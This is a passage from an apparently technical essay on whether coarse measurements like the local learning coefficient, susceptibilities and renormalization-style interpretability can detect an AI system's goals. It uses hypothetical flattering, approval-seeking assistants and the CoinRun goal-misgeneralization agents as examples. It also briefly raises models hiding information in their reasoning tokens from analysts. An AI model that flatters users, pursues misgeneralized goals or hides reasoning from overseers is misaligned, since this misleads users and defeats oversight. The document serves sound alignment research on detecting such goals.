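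The learner has a single data point, x = 1 and y = 1. Many functions fit it, including f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest LLC because its weights can change in so many ways without changing the function. The learner would then favor a complicated function where a person would choose a simple one. Skalse expects the same result in a larger version with 500,000 weights and 50,000 data points.

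The example doesn't seem to work as stated. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of Lau and colleagues' paper, replied in the comments that it was unclear which solution had the lower LLC. In fact, their LLCs are equal. With one data point at x = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. Changing θ₁ always changes this sum, whatever the other weights are, so exactly one direction in weight space affects the loss near every solution, and the LLC is 1/2.

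It is easy to build a model for which Skalse's point holds. One example is f(x) = (1 − θ³)x⁴, where θ is the only weight. At θ = 0 the function is x⁴. If that is the true function, the loss near θ = 0 grows as θ⁶, which gives an LLC of 1/6. At θ = 1 the function is zero everywhere. If that is the true function, the loss near θ = 1 grows as (θ − 1)², which gives an LLC of 1/2. So x⁴ has the lower LLC, although most people would call it the more complicated function. Murfet readily agreed that such models exist.

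Skalse's broader objection concerns inductive bias, a learner's tendency to pick some solutions over others that fit equally well. This bias depends on the prior over weights and on the parameter-function map, the rule that turns weights into a function. Skalse argues that singular learning theory abstracts away from both and so can't explain why neural networks generalize. This seems a fair description of the general theorems. As long as the prior gives the solutions some probability, its exact shape affects only terms that don't grow with n. The map matters through λ, but the theorems don't give λ's value for any particular network.

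Skalse prefers to study the map from weights to functions directly. Random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, and on this view each extra bit in a function's shortest description roughly halves its probability. A function that takes 10 more bits to describe would turn up about 1,000 times less often. Skalse thinks training is roughly like drawing random weights until some fit the data, which would explain why networks usually find simple functions.

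Murfet replied that the LLC was never meant to measure how simple a function is in itself. It measures complexity relative to a model, as the cost of improving weights that are already almost right. Murfet called this a "microscopic" statement rather than a "macroscopic" one, because it concerns a very small neighbourhood of the solution. (The LLC is still a macroscopic observable in the same sense as loss and sharpness.)

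Murfet also separated two puzzles about generalization. One is how a model with more weights than it needs can generalize at all. A classical formula for choosing between models adds a penalty of ½ log n for each weight, where n is the number of examples. With a million weights and 20,000 examples, the total is about 5 million. Singular learning theory replaces this total with λ log n, which can be far smaller. Murfet thinks the theory nearly solves this puzzle, subject to doubts about whether results for very large n apply in practice and about the gap between Bayesian updating and ordinary training.

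The other puzzle is why neural networks in particular generalize well on the data people actually give them. Murfet conceded that the theory is far from solving this puzzle but argued that it makes the question more precise. For large n, one version of the expected error is L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is roughly the loss at the solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much predictions vary across the posterior. If λ + ν is 200 and n is 20,000, the second term is 0.01. The remaining question is why these quantities are small for neural networks on natural data.

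Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism, put better than in the post. By the end they agreed on nearly all the technical points. Both expected the theory to be useful for understanding sudden changes during training. Skalse also thought that a low LLC almost certainly goes with simplicity in real neural networks, but considered this an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the theory's mathematics. Murfet accepted that popular accounts had led some readers to believe the second puzzle was solved. They still disagreed about where to look for its solution, and Skalse didn't find the first puzzle very mysterious.

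Another commenter gave a reason to expect the connection with simplicity. If a network with three neurons generated the data and the learner has four, the spare neuron gives the learner's weights more freedom than they would have if the data required all four. Data from a smaller network therefore lead to solutions with a lower LLC. This argument is persuasive if small networks are a good model of the world, but that assumption is much of what Skalse wanted explained.

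Researchers have since filled in some of what the general theory leaves open. Besides Cullen and colleagues' formulas, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds on the LLC for another class of small networks. Neither result applies to networks like language models.

This exchange matters for the labels because even if everyone agreed that honesty is easier to describe than flattery, someone would still have to measure whether honesty has the lower LLC in a given network.

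### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the trained weights and record how much the loss rises. At each step, their procedure moves the weights slightly downhill on a batch of training data, adds random noise, and pulls them gently back towards their trained values. After enough steps, the weights it visits are approximately samples from a local version of the posterior, in which nβ takes the place of n, with β = 1/log n. The estimate is

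λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained weights)

A single weight w with loss ½sw² shows why this works. If we ignore the pull, the average of w² in the local posterior is 1/(nβs). The curvature s then cancels in the average rise in the loss, which is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct LLC.

Suppose a network trained on 20,000 examples has a loss of 1.700, and the samples have an average loss of 1.725. Here nβ is about 2,020, so the estimated LLC is about 50.

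Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together. Mathematicians have worked out the exact values for these networks, and the method's estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights. Other networks usually have no known values to check the estimates against. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that without them, it can be hard to tell whether the sampling has converged, and choosing its settings can take a lot of work. The paper's own method gives exact answers, but only for models with two weights.

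Differences in LLC estimates between similar networks are probably more trustworthy than absolute values. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, its LLC fell and its test accuracy rose, while the training loss reached zero in most runs. The LLC can therefore distinguish networks with the same training loss, but in this experiment the networks differed in how well they generalized to more images of the same kind. An LLC estimate of 50 for an assistant would not, on its own, be evidence about whether the assistant was honest.

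### How an average responds to new data

The LLC estimate averages the rise in loss over the local posterior, but one could average any other function of the weights in the same way. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) call such a function an observable and measure how its average responds to small changes in the training data.

Suppose a share h of the training data comes from a new source instead of the usual one. The loss at each setting of the weights becomes L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the usual data. Write ⟨φ⟩ for the posterior average of an observable φ. Its susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes, divided by nβ:

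χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

The average is a ratio. The numerator adds up φ × e^(−nβ(L + hΔL)) over all the weights, in proportion to their prior probability, and the denominator adds up the same expression without φ. Differentiating the numerator contributes −nβ⟨φΔL⟩. Differentiating the denominator contributes +nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. After dividing by nβ, we get

χ = −(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

So the susceptibility is minus the covariance between the observable and the change in loss. Analysts can therefore use samples around an existing network to estimate how it would respond to different data, without retraining it.

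For example, suppose the posterior is evenly split between flattering weights, for which φ = 1, and honest weights, for which φ = 0. The new source consists of conversations with mistaken users, marked by experts. Compared with ordinary data, the loss on these conversations is 0.5 higher for the flattering weights and 0.1 lower for the honest ones. The covariance is ½ × ½ × 0.6 = 0.15, so the susceptibility is −0.15. If nβ is 1,000, replacing 0.1% of the data lowers the probability of flattery by about 0.15, from 0.50 to 0.35.

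This result is directly about what the network pursues only because φ was defined that way. The analyst chooses the observable, and the mathematics works equally well for any choice. Nobody knows how to write a function that takes a language model's weights and returns 1 if the model wants approval. An analyst could instead choose a behaviour, such as how often the network agrees with a fixed set of mistaken users, or how much higher a reward model (a network trained on human comparisons to score responses) scores one response than another. As with any behavioural test, someone must already suspect flattery to choose a measure of it.

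Baker and colleagues chose observables that refer to parts of the network rather than to goals. They studied a transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. The observable for each head is how much the loss rises when only that head's weights vary. They measured how each observable changes when an individual token counts for more. They did this for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, then looked for groups of heads that respond alike.

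The strongest pattern, which accounted for more than 95% of the variation in each layer, separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The second accounted for less than 2%, but in four independent training runs it separated the heads that help to continue repeated sequences (the "induction circuit") from all the others. This is encouraging because the observables were defined without reference to repetition. But earlier researchers had already identified the circuit, and without their work the second pattern would have been much harder to interpret.

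The shape of the loss around the trained weights seems to contribute to the differences this kind of measurement finds between heads. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) repeats it with plain random noise in place of posterior samples, and the responses of different heads become much more alike.

### Choosing data to change what a network learns

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation backwards. With several observables and several sources of data, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ. For small changes, and leaving out the factor nβ, the matrix converts a change dh in the mix of data into a change dμ in the averages:

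dμ = χ dh

An engineer who wants a particular change in the averages can solve for the data:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired result, or comes as close to it as possible. Suppose one source moves the first observable by 2 per unit of added weight, another moves the second observable by 0.1, and neither has any other effect. Raising the first observable by 0.02 then takes 0.01 of added weight, while raising the second by the same amount takes 0.2, which may be too large for a formula that assumes small changes.

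Wang and Murfet sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit by giving more or less weight to the tokens this method picks out. With a related method, they influenced which of two rules small transformers learned for classifying strings of brackets. The theory describes the posterior, so using it to steer ordinary training requires assuming that training finds solutions the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet regard this as a hypothesis that their results support.

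Wang and Murfet note that no reweighting of the data will reach a target that lies entirely outside the directions in which the data can move the observables. The two perceptron teachers are an example. An engineer who wanted a copy of (u, v) rather than (u, −v) could use the overlap between v and the second block of the weights as the observable. But if the second block of every available input is zero, ΔL doesn't depend on that block of the weights. If the prior also treats the blocks independently, the covariance between ΔL and the observable is zero, so the susceptibility to every source is zero. To steer the student, the engineer would need at least a few examples in which the second block of the input varies. For an assistant, these would be conversations with users who are convinced of something false.

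## Formal argument: when a coarse measurement can and cannot reveal a goal

Four arguments seem to support the claim that macroscopic observables by construction cannot reveal goals, so that no improvement in measuring loss or complexity could reveal them. This is much stronger than the claim that today's measurements fail to do so. Each argument is sound, but only for quantities that satisfy its premises, and some coarse quantities do not.

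### Solutions that agree on the training data

Suppose two networks give the same output on every training input. Any quantity computed only from those outputs, such as training loss or accuracy, is then equal for both. Even a complete list of the outputs would not distinguish the networks, so the problem is not that the measurement is coarse.

Language models output probabilities, so two of them would rarely agree exactly. But suppose the honest assistant A and the approval-seeking assistant B give each training token probabilities that differ by a factor of at most 1.001. Their losses on each token then differ by at most ln 1.001, or about 0.001, and so do their average losses. The average losses of two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights could easily be further apart.

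The premise covers only the trained networks' outputs on the training inputs. A measurement can go beyond these by using other inputs, as the test with the 200 mistaken users did, or by keeping the training inputs and varying the weights, as the LLC does. The LLC depends on the outputs of neighbouring networks, which can differ even when the two trained networks give the same outputs on the training inputs.

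A network with a single weight θ and two inputs, x and z, shows how this works. Its output is

f = θ²(1 − θ)x + θz

Suppose z is zero in every training example and the correct output is always zero. Then θ = 0 and θ = 1 both fit perfectly, but when z is 3, the network with θ = 0 outputs 0 and the one with θ = 1 outputs 3. The squared error on the training data is proportional to θ⁴(1 − θ)². It grows as θ⁴ near θ = 0, which gives an LLC of 1/4, and as (1 − θ)² near θ = 1, which gives an LLC of 1/2. We can therefore use the LLC to distinguish two solutions whose training outputs are identical.

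Replacing θz with (1 − θ)z leaves the training loss and both LLCs unchanged, but the network with θ = 0 is now the one that responds to z. So the network with an LLC of 1/4 ignores z in one model and responds to it in the other.

### Goals related by a symmetry

Some quantities that depend on nearby weights are also uninformative, because of symmetry. Let T be a transformation that turns every network with goal A into one with goal B, and the reverse. Suppose T leaves the data, the prior and the architecture unchanged, so that a network with weights w and its partner with weights Tw have the same posterior probability. If an observable O is invariant, meaning that O(Tw) = O(w), then every network with goal A has an equally probable partner with goal B and the same value of O. The posterior averages for the two goals must therefore be equal:

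⟨O⟩_A = ⟨O⟩_B

More data would not separate them, and neither would measuring a thousand invariant observables, since the partners agree on all of them.

Magnets are the classic example. In the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism, each point of a grid has a spin of +1 or −1. The energy is

E = −J × (the sum of s·s′ over all neighbouring pairs of spins)

If J is positive, neighbouring spins that agree lower the energy, so at low temperature nearly all the spins point the same way. Reversing every spin changes both signs in each product, so the energy stays the same, but the magnetization, which is the average spin, changes sign. Energy and magnetization are both single numbers for the whole magnet, but only the magnetization depends on which way the spins point.

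If J is negative, neighbours tend to take opposite values, and the material is an antiferromagnet. On a square grid its ordered states are the two possible checkerboards. Both have zero magnetization, as does a disordered material. To tell the checkerboards apart, physicists use the staggered magnetization, for which they reverse the sign of every second spin before averaging. Four spins in a ring are enough to show the differences:

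| Spins | Sum of neighbouring products | Magnetization | Staggered magnetization |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| − − − − | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| + − + − | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| − + − + | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| + + − − | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The staggered magnetization is as coarse as the ordinary magnetization, but calculating it requires knowing which spins to reverse. A material with 1,000 spins has about 10³⁰¹ possible patterns of reversals. Physicists found antiferromagnetic order experimentally by scattering neutrons off crystals, which reveals how strongly the spins follow each regularly repeating pattern. This works because the order in crystals is regular, which leaves few patterns to check. Nobody has a similarly short list of patterns to check when looking for an AI system's goals.

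The argument also fails if the symmetry is broken, even slightly. A magnetic field of strength h adds −h times the sum of the spins to the energy. With 1,000 spins and a field of 0.01, the energy is 20 lower when all the spins point along the field than when they all point against it. Anyone who knows the field's direction can work out the magnet's direction from its energy.

The perceptron teachers (u, v) and (u, −v) have an exact symmetry of this kind if the second block of every training input is zero and the prior treats v and −v alike. Honesty and approval-seeking probably don't have one, because B must also predict what users want to hear, which could easily change its LLC. The exact symmetries that we know of in large networks, such as swapping two neurons along with their connections, don't change what the network does, so they can't exchange two goals that lead to different behaviour.

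We should therefore expect some coarse measurements to correlate with goals. But researchers would have to find the strength and direction of each correlation by studying networks whose goals they already knew. They would also need some reason to think the correlation held in other networks.

### How much one number can carry

A third argument compares the information needed to identify a goal with the information an LLC estimate can provide. Suppose an assistant has one of 1,024 goals, all equally likely as far as we know. Identifying the goal takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Suppose also that LLC estimates range from 40 to 80 and are accurate to within 2.5 either way. That gives about eight distinguishable levels, which carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. On average, at least 7 bits of uncertainty remain, and even the best method of guessing the goal from the estimate would be right at most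 8 times in 1,024.

The figure of 1,024 is arbitrary and may be far too low. If a goal is just a ranking of outcomes, ten outcomes allow about 3.6 million goals, and identifying one takes nearly 22 bits.

Three bits is only an upper limit. A loss measured to six decimal places has many levels, but it can't show whether an assistant is A or B if both have the same loss. When the levels differ between goals, analysts can infer the goal only if they know which level goes with which goal.

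The limit applies to a single number of limited precision. Four readings with eight levels each can carry up to 12 bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 goals if the readings didn't duplicate one another. Sharpness and the LLC probably overlap somewhat, because both depend on the shape of the loss. A single LLC estimate could also be enough in principle if it were accurate to within about 0.02. A more promising option is a long vector of coarse measurements. Baker and colleagues' susceptibilities for 16 attention heads and 20,000 tokens give 320,000 numbers for each dataset, although many of them vary together.

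Someone deciding whether to release a model might only need to know whether its goal is dangerous, and a yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information. If 1% of the possible goals are dangerous, the answer contains about 0.08 bits on average. The counting argument therefore can't rule out using a single number to detect a dangerous goal, even if that number would be useless for identifying which goal the model has.

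### What coarse-graining keeps

The last argument is that coarse-graining discards exactly the details that determine a goal. Whether this is true depends on how one chooses what to discard. Physicists have a systematic way of choosing, called renormalization. On a grid of spins, they might replace each 2×2 block with one variable, such as its average spin, work out how the blocks influence one another, and repeat. After five rounds, each variable represents 1,024 spins.

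A variable is relevant if its influence grows each round and irrelevant if its influence shrinks. In an ordinary magnet, an external field is relevant. When the four spins in a block all point the same way, the field acts on the block four times as strongly as on one spin, so a field of 0.001 grows to about 1 after five rounds. A field that pushes neighbouring spins in opposite directions cancels out within each block, so it disappears after one round.

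In an antiferromagnet, however, this alternating field selects between the two checkerboards. Averaging the spins in each block, which works well for a ferromagnet, would give zero everywhere for both checkerboards and erase all trace of the order in the first round. Averaging the staggered spins instead would preserve it.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying these ideas to the inside of neural networks. It stresses that the relevance of an internal feature depends on what one observes and at what scale, so a feature can be relevant to one class of behaviours and irrelevant to another. This dependence is the main worry for safety, because someone who kept only the details needed to preserve the loss might discard the ones that determine whether an assistant flatters its users.

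In the proposed method, an analyst starts with a set of features, a way of ordering them from coarse to fine, and one or more observables with a tolerance for error. The observable could be accuracy at predicting the next token or a test of behaviour that matters for safety. The method should return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they contribute to the observable, and a bound on the influence of everything it left out.

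Scale is easy to define in a crystal, where it is a distance, but much harder in a network. Greenspan and colleagues discuss sparse autoencoders, tools that describe a network's internal activity using many features, only a few of which are active at once. A small autoencoder might find one feature for scientists, which a larger one splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. In language models, they contrast topic, tone and speaker identity, which stay stable over long stretches of text, with finer details such as grammar. They expect that a network's natural scale, if it has one, will probably combine several scales researchers can already track.

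The guarantee they hope for is that, given the coarse description, changes confined to the discarded details can't move an observable X by more than some small amount ε. A simple case shows how ε depends on X. Suppose the activity along a discarded direction never strays more than 0.1 from its average, and X changes by at most g for each unit of activity. Then

|change in X| ≤ 0.1 × g

If X is the loss and g is 0.01, discarding this direction changes the loss by at most 0.001. If X is the share of mistaken users the assistant sides with and g is 3, the bound is 0.3. For an assistant like B, which sides with 70% of these users, we could then conclude from the coarse description only that the share is between 40% and 100%. (These numbers are invented.) A small bound on the loss therefore doesn't imply a small bound on flattery. Such a bound would also cover rare behaviour, which averages can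 hide. But it needs a value of g that holds for every possible input, and that would be hard to establish for a large language model.

Some variables cause trouble even though they shrink under coarse-graining. Physicists call them "dangerously irrelevant". In a standard theory of magnets, the energy at magnetization m is −½am² + ¼um⁴, where a and u are positive. It is lowest at

m = √(a/u)

In more than four dimensions, u shrinks as the physicist zooms out, but it can't be ignored. When u falls by a factor of 100, the predicted m rises tenfold, and setting u to zero leaves no finite answer. Greenspan and colleagues list quantities like u among the ways their approach could fail in a network. They also mention the concern that a model could hide information in apparently random tokens of its written reasoning. An analyst who treated those tokens as noise would discard that information.

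Some methods search for the right coarse variable automatically. One looks for the short summary of a small region of a material that carries the most information about what lies beyond a buffer zone around it. In an antiferromagnet, this summary should be the staggered magnetization, because knowing which checkerboard pattern the region has tells us which one to expect far away. A physicist would not have to guess which spins to reverse. The method needs a notion of distance, though, and it is not obvious which parts of a network count as near one another.

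This is a research agenda, and nobody yet has such a guarantee for a language model. Greenspan and colleagues expect guarantees first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They think a probabilistic version is more achievable than a strict one, and acknowledge that the guarantees may weaken in messier settings or that the tools may require too many resources for the largest models. They propose starting with a toy model of how features combine across scales, probably trained on artificial data with a known structure.

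Under the agenda, coarse-graining need not discard goals, because an analyst can choose an observable that depends on them. The analyst still has to specify that observable, as with susceptibilities, and this is much easier for a disposition than for a goal.

### Complete behaviour does not determine a goal either

Part of this difficulty would remain even if we could measure behaviour completely. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows a person's policy π, which specifies exactly what the person would do in every situation. The observer tries to explain the policy with a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. An explanation fits if p(R) = π.

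They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof is one line long. Take the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. This may seem like a trick, but there are other planners that do use the reward function and are no more helpful. Three explanations fit an assistant that always gives true answers:

| Planner | Reward function |
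|---|---|
| chooses the answer with the highest score | true answers score 1, others 0 |
| chooses the answer with the lowest score | true answers score −1, others 0 |
| always gives true answers, whatever the scores | every answer scores 0 |

The second explanation reverses both the planner and the reward function of the first. Any explanation can be reversed in this way. If −p is the planner that flips the sign of a reward function before applying p, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. This is like reversing every spin in a magnet. The reversal replaces a goal with its opposite but leaves every measurement of behaviour unchanged.

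Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both signs takes only a few extra instructions, so opposite goals have nearly equal complexity. The explanations in the table are also almost as simple as any that fit, because any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, and a short program can construct the table's explanations from the policy.

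Suppose the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour takes 10,000 bits and the extra instructions take 200. Then each of these degenerate explanations takes at most 10,200 bits. The explanation we would consider reasonable probably takes more, since it has to separate what the person wants from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture that the reasonable explanation is longer. All their results about simplicity assume a sensible programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right explanation was very short.

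"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation can't supply. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

The result concerns people, but the same mathematics applies to an AI system that we know only by its behaviour. Researchers can also look inside a network. If one part scored possible answers and another selected the answer with the highest score, that would be good evidence against the planner that chooses the answer with the lowest. But researchers would still have to justify treating the first part as the goal and the second as the planner.

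*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that are still learning what to do. It assumes that the learner has no regret, meaning that its average shortfall per step relative to the best choices in hindsight falls towards zero. An observer sees the learner's actions but not its rewards.

Suppose there are four possible actions and the learner always takes the first. It has no regret whether the first action has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, or all four have a reward of 1/4. The distance between these two reward functions is about 0.87, so any estimate of the reward function must be wrong by at least 0.43 for one of them, however long the observer watches. The difference could matter for safety, because an agent with the first reward function would have a reason to stop someone from making the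 first action unavailable, while an agent that valued all four equally would not.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that observers can do better if the learner makes informative mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the action's estimated reward and β measures how reliably the learner picks the action it estimates to be best. If β is 1 and the learner takes one action three times as often as another, their estimated rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. As the learner's estimates improve, the observer can recover the whole reward function, apart from a constant added to every reward. But the observer has to assume how the learner turns rewards into actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't avoid assumptions of this sort. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture the limits of human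 rationality.

### Whether safety needs goals at all

One reply is that safety may depend only on dispositions. An assistant that wanted to give false answers but always chose the answer it valued least would behave exactly like an honest one. As long as neither changed, the two would be equally safe. On the dispositionalist view of desire, there might be no fact about which of the two we had.

This reply is persuasive about complete policies, but nobody observes a complete policy. People often infer goals to predict behaviour in situations they haven't seen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer can learn to predict a no-regret learner's preferred action with little total error by guessing that it will do what it did the last time it faced the same situation. But they warn that knowing only the best action might not be very useful, because we may want a reward function that still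 leads to good behaviour in a different environment.

The two assistants could also respond differently to further training. If training repaired the perverse assistant's planner so that it chose the answers it valued most, that assistant would start giving false answers, while the honest assistant would stay the same. A defender of the reply could say that a system's response to further training is itself a disposition, which testers can measure by training copies of the system. That seems right, and it makes the problem more tractable, because testers would have to choose the right situations and kinds of training to test but would not have to separate a goal from a planner.

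### Conditions for carrying goal content

A coarse observable can carry goal content if it meets all of these conditions:

- It depends on something besides the trained network's outputs on the training inputs, such as its outputs on other inputs, its internal activity or the behaviour of networks with nearby weights.
- Its value differs between the goals in question, so it can't be invariant under a symmetry that exchanges them.
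- It has enough distinguishable levels for the question, after allowing for measurement error. One number may be enough to raise an alarm, but picking out one goal among many will usually take several.
- The coarse-graining behind it preserves the details that affect the behaviour of interest, and not only those that affect the loss.
- Someone knows which values go with which goals, either from theory or from networks whose goals are already known.
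- If the question is about the goal itself and not only about dispositions, there is a defensible assumption about how the system turns goals into actions.

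## Small-model experiments: equal training loss, different learned rules

Small artificial tasks are the easiest way to get networks whose goals or rules are known. Researchers can set up a task in which two rules fit all the training data, train many networks on it, and test each network on other inputs to find out which rule it learned. They can then check whether a macroscopic observable such as the LLC differs between the two kinds of network.

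### Two rules for parentheses

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Under the Nested rule, a string is true if every closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one and no opening one is left unmatched. Under the Equal-Count rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, in any order.

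| String | Nested | Equal-Count | Type present in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | true | true | yes |
|)) | false | false | yes |
|)( | false | true | no |

Half of the million training strings satisfied both rules and the other half satisfied neither, so a network could get every answer right by following either rule. Li and colleagues held back 1,000 strings that satisfy Equal-Count but not Nested, like the last one in the table. They defined out-of-distribution accuracy as the share of these strings that a network rejects, which is 1 for a network that follows Nested and 0 for one that follows Equal-Count.

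They trained 270 networks, varying the number of layers and attention heads, the starting weights, the order of the data and the weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step). All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the types used in training. On the held-back strings, most fell into two clusters, one with accuracy near 0 and the other with high accuracy.

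The architecture strongly affected which rule a network learned. One-layer networks never learned Nested. Weight decay made two-layer networks more likely to learn Nested and three-layer networks more likely to learn Equal-Count. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on settings like depth and weight decay, which fits Murfet's view that the LLC measures complexity relative to a model. Nobody could therefore have predicted which rule a given network would favour from the wording of the two rules alone.

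Li and colleagues also found a way to predict a network's rule without the held-back strings. In some networks, an attention head consistently singled out positions where the string up to that point had more closing parentheses than opening ones. Networks with such a head usually followed Nested. This is a much finer measurement than the LLC, and the researchers thought to look for such a head because they had Nested in mind.

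Surprisingly, the most common kind of these heads seems to work against the rule. When Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, networks with this kind of head rejected more of the held-back strings than before. A measurement can therefore predict which rule a network learned without identifying the mechanism behind it. This is encouraging for coarse measurements, which rarely identify mechanisms, but a correlation without a known cause could easily fail in networks trained differently.

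### Steering networks towards one rule

Wang and Murfet used some of these networks to test patterning, the method of choosing training data to steer what a network learns. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. They therefore looked for training strings that would raise one rule's LLC more than the other's.

They estimated the LLCs of 15 networks on the original data, but they discuss only how the LLC changed with the data, not which rule had the lower LLC at first. The theory suggests that the difference was either very small or did not determine which rule the networks learned. With 200,000 training strings, a difference of 1 in the LLC makes the rule with the lower LLC 200,000 times more probable. When Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks on the original data, most learned Equal-Count but some learned Nested, and the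 mean out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.310. If the posterior odds were about 2 to 1, the LLCs would have to differ by less than 0.1, ignoring the smaller terms in the free energy. It seems more likely that ordinary training does not choose between the rules in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and that the starting weights and the order of the data often determine which rule a network learns.

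To find useful strings, Wang and Murfet took 30 of the original networks and picked the three with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy (about 0.91) to represent Nested and the three with the lowest (0.111, 0.001 and 0.000) to represent Equal-Count. They measured each network's susceptibility to each of 1,024 training strings, which here means how much the network's LLC would change if that string were weighted more heavily. They then selected the strings for which susceptibility differed most between the two groups.

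Two types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, like (()))). "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and the closing ones tend to be ahead for most of the string, as in ))(). Adding more "almost nested" strings should raise the LLC of Nested networks, and adding more "almost equal" strings should raise the LLC of Equal-Count networks. Despite its name, each type should therefore make networks less likely to learn the rule it is named after. Both rules reject all of these strings, so a person would have trouble guessing which rule either type favours.

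Wang and Murfet made two new datasets by replacing some of the strings that both rules reject. They replaced more than a third of these strings with "almost nested" strings in one dataset, and about two thirds with "almost equal" strings in the other. They then trained 100 new networks on each.

| Training data | LLC of Nested networks | LLC of Equal-Count networks | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy of new networks |
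|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | rose substantially | barely changed | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | fell a lot | fell less | 0.497 |

The first dataset worked as Wang and Murfet had predicted, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The second moved the networks towards Nested, as intended, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet had chosen the "almost equal" strings to raise the LLC of Equal-Count networks. Instead, the LLC fell for both kinds of network, and further for the Nested ones.

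Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes may have been too large for a formula that assumes infinitesimal ones, which is plausible because they replaced about two thirds of the negative examples. But the mistake could matter in practice. If the LLC had fallen further for Equal-Count than for Nested, the theory would have favoured the wrong rule, and an engineer who trusted the original prediction would not have known.

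### What the LLC added

Wang and Murfet labeled the networks by their answers to the held-back strings before comparing any susceptibilities. Without these labels, they would not have known which strings to add for which rule.

Unlike the labels, the susceptibilities connected each rule to ordinary training strings that both rules classify identically, and this was enough to change what new networks learned. The measurements also distinguish the two kinds of network, because switching to the data with more "almost nested" strings raises the LLC of a Nested network but hardly affects that of an Equal-Count network. Someone who knew this could probably classify another network of the same design without testing it on any held-back strings.

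An engineer who already has strings like `)(` could more simply add some of them to the training data with the right answer. Patterning would be more useful if there were enough of these strings to label a few networks but too few to train on, or if training on them would spoil them as tests.

The analyst might not even need the labels. They could measure the susceptibilities of 30 unlabelled networks and see whether the networks form groups. If they did, the strings that best separated the groups might suggest how the groups differ. Strings that are nested until their last two symbols, for example, are a fairly strong hint that the difference involves nesting. Wang and Murfet did not try this. With an assistant, the analyst would have to find such hints in conversations, and it is unclear whether honesty and approval-seeking would be as easy to recognize as nesting.

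### Agents that pursued the wrong goal

Classifying parentheses is not much like pursuing a goal. The best-known experiments that come closer are by Langosco and colleagues (2022), who studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes their results. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved it, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agents collected every key, although they needed only half.

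Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the CoinRun agents got a reward only for collecting the coin, so the designers had specified the goal correctly. In every training level, going to the end earned the same reward, so no one could have determined from the training rewards which of the two goals the agents had learned.

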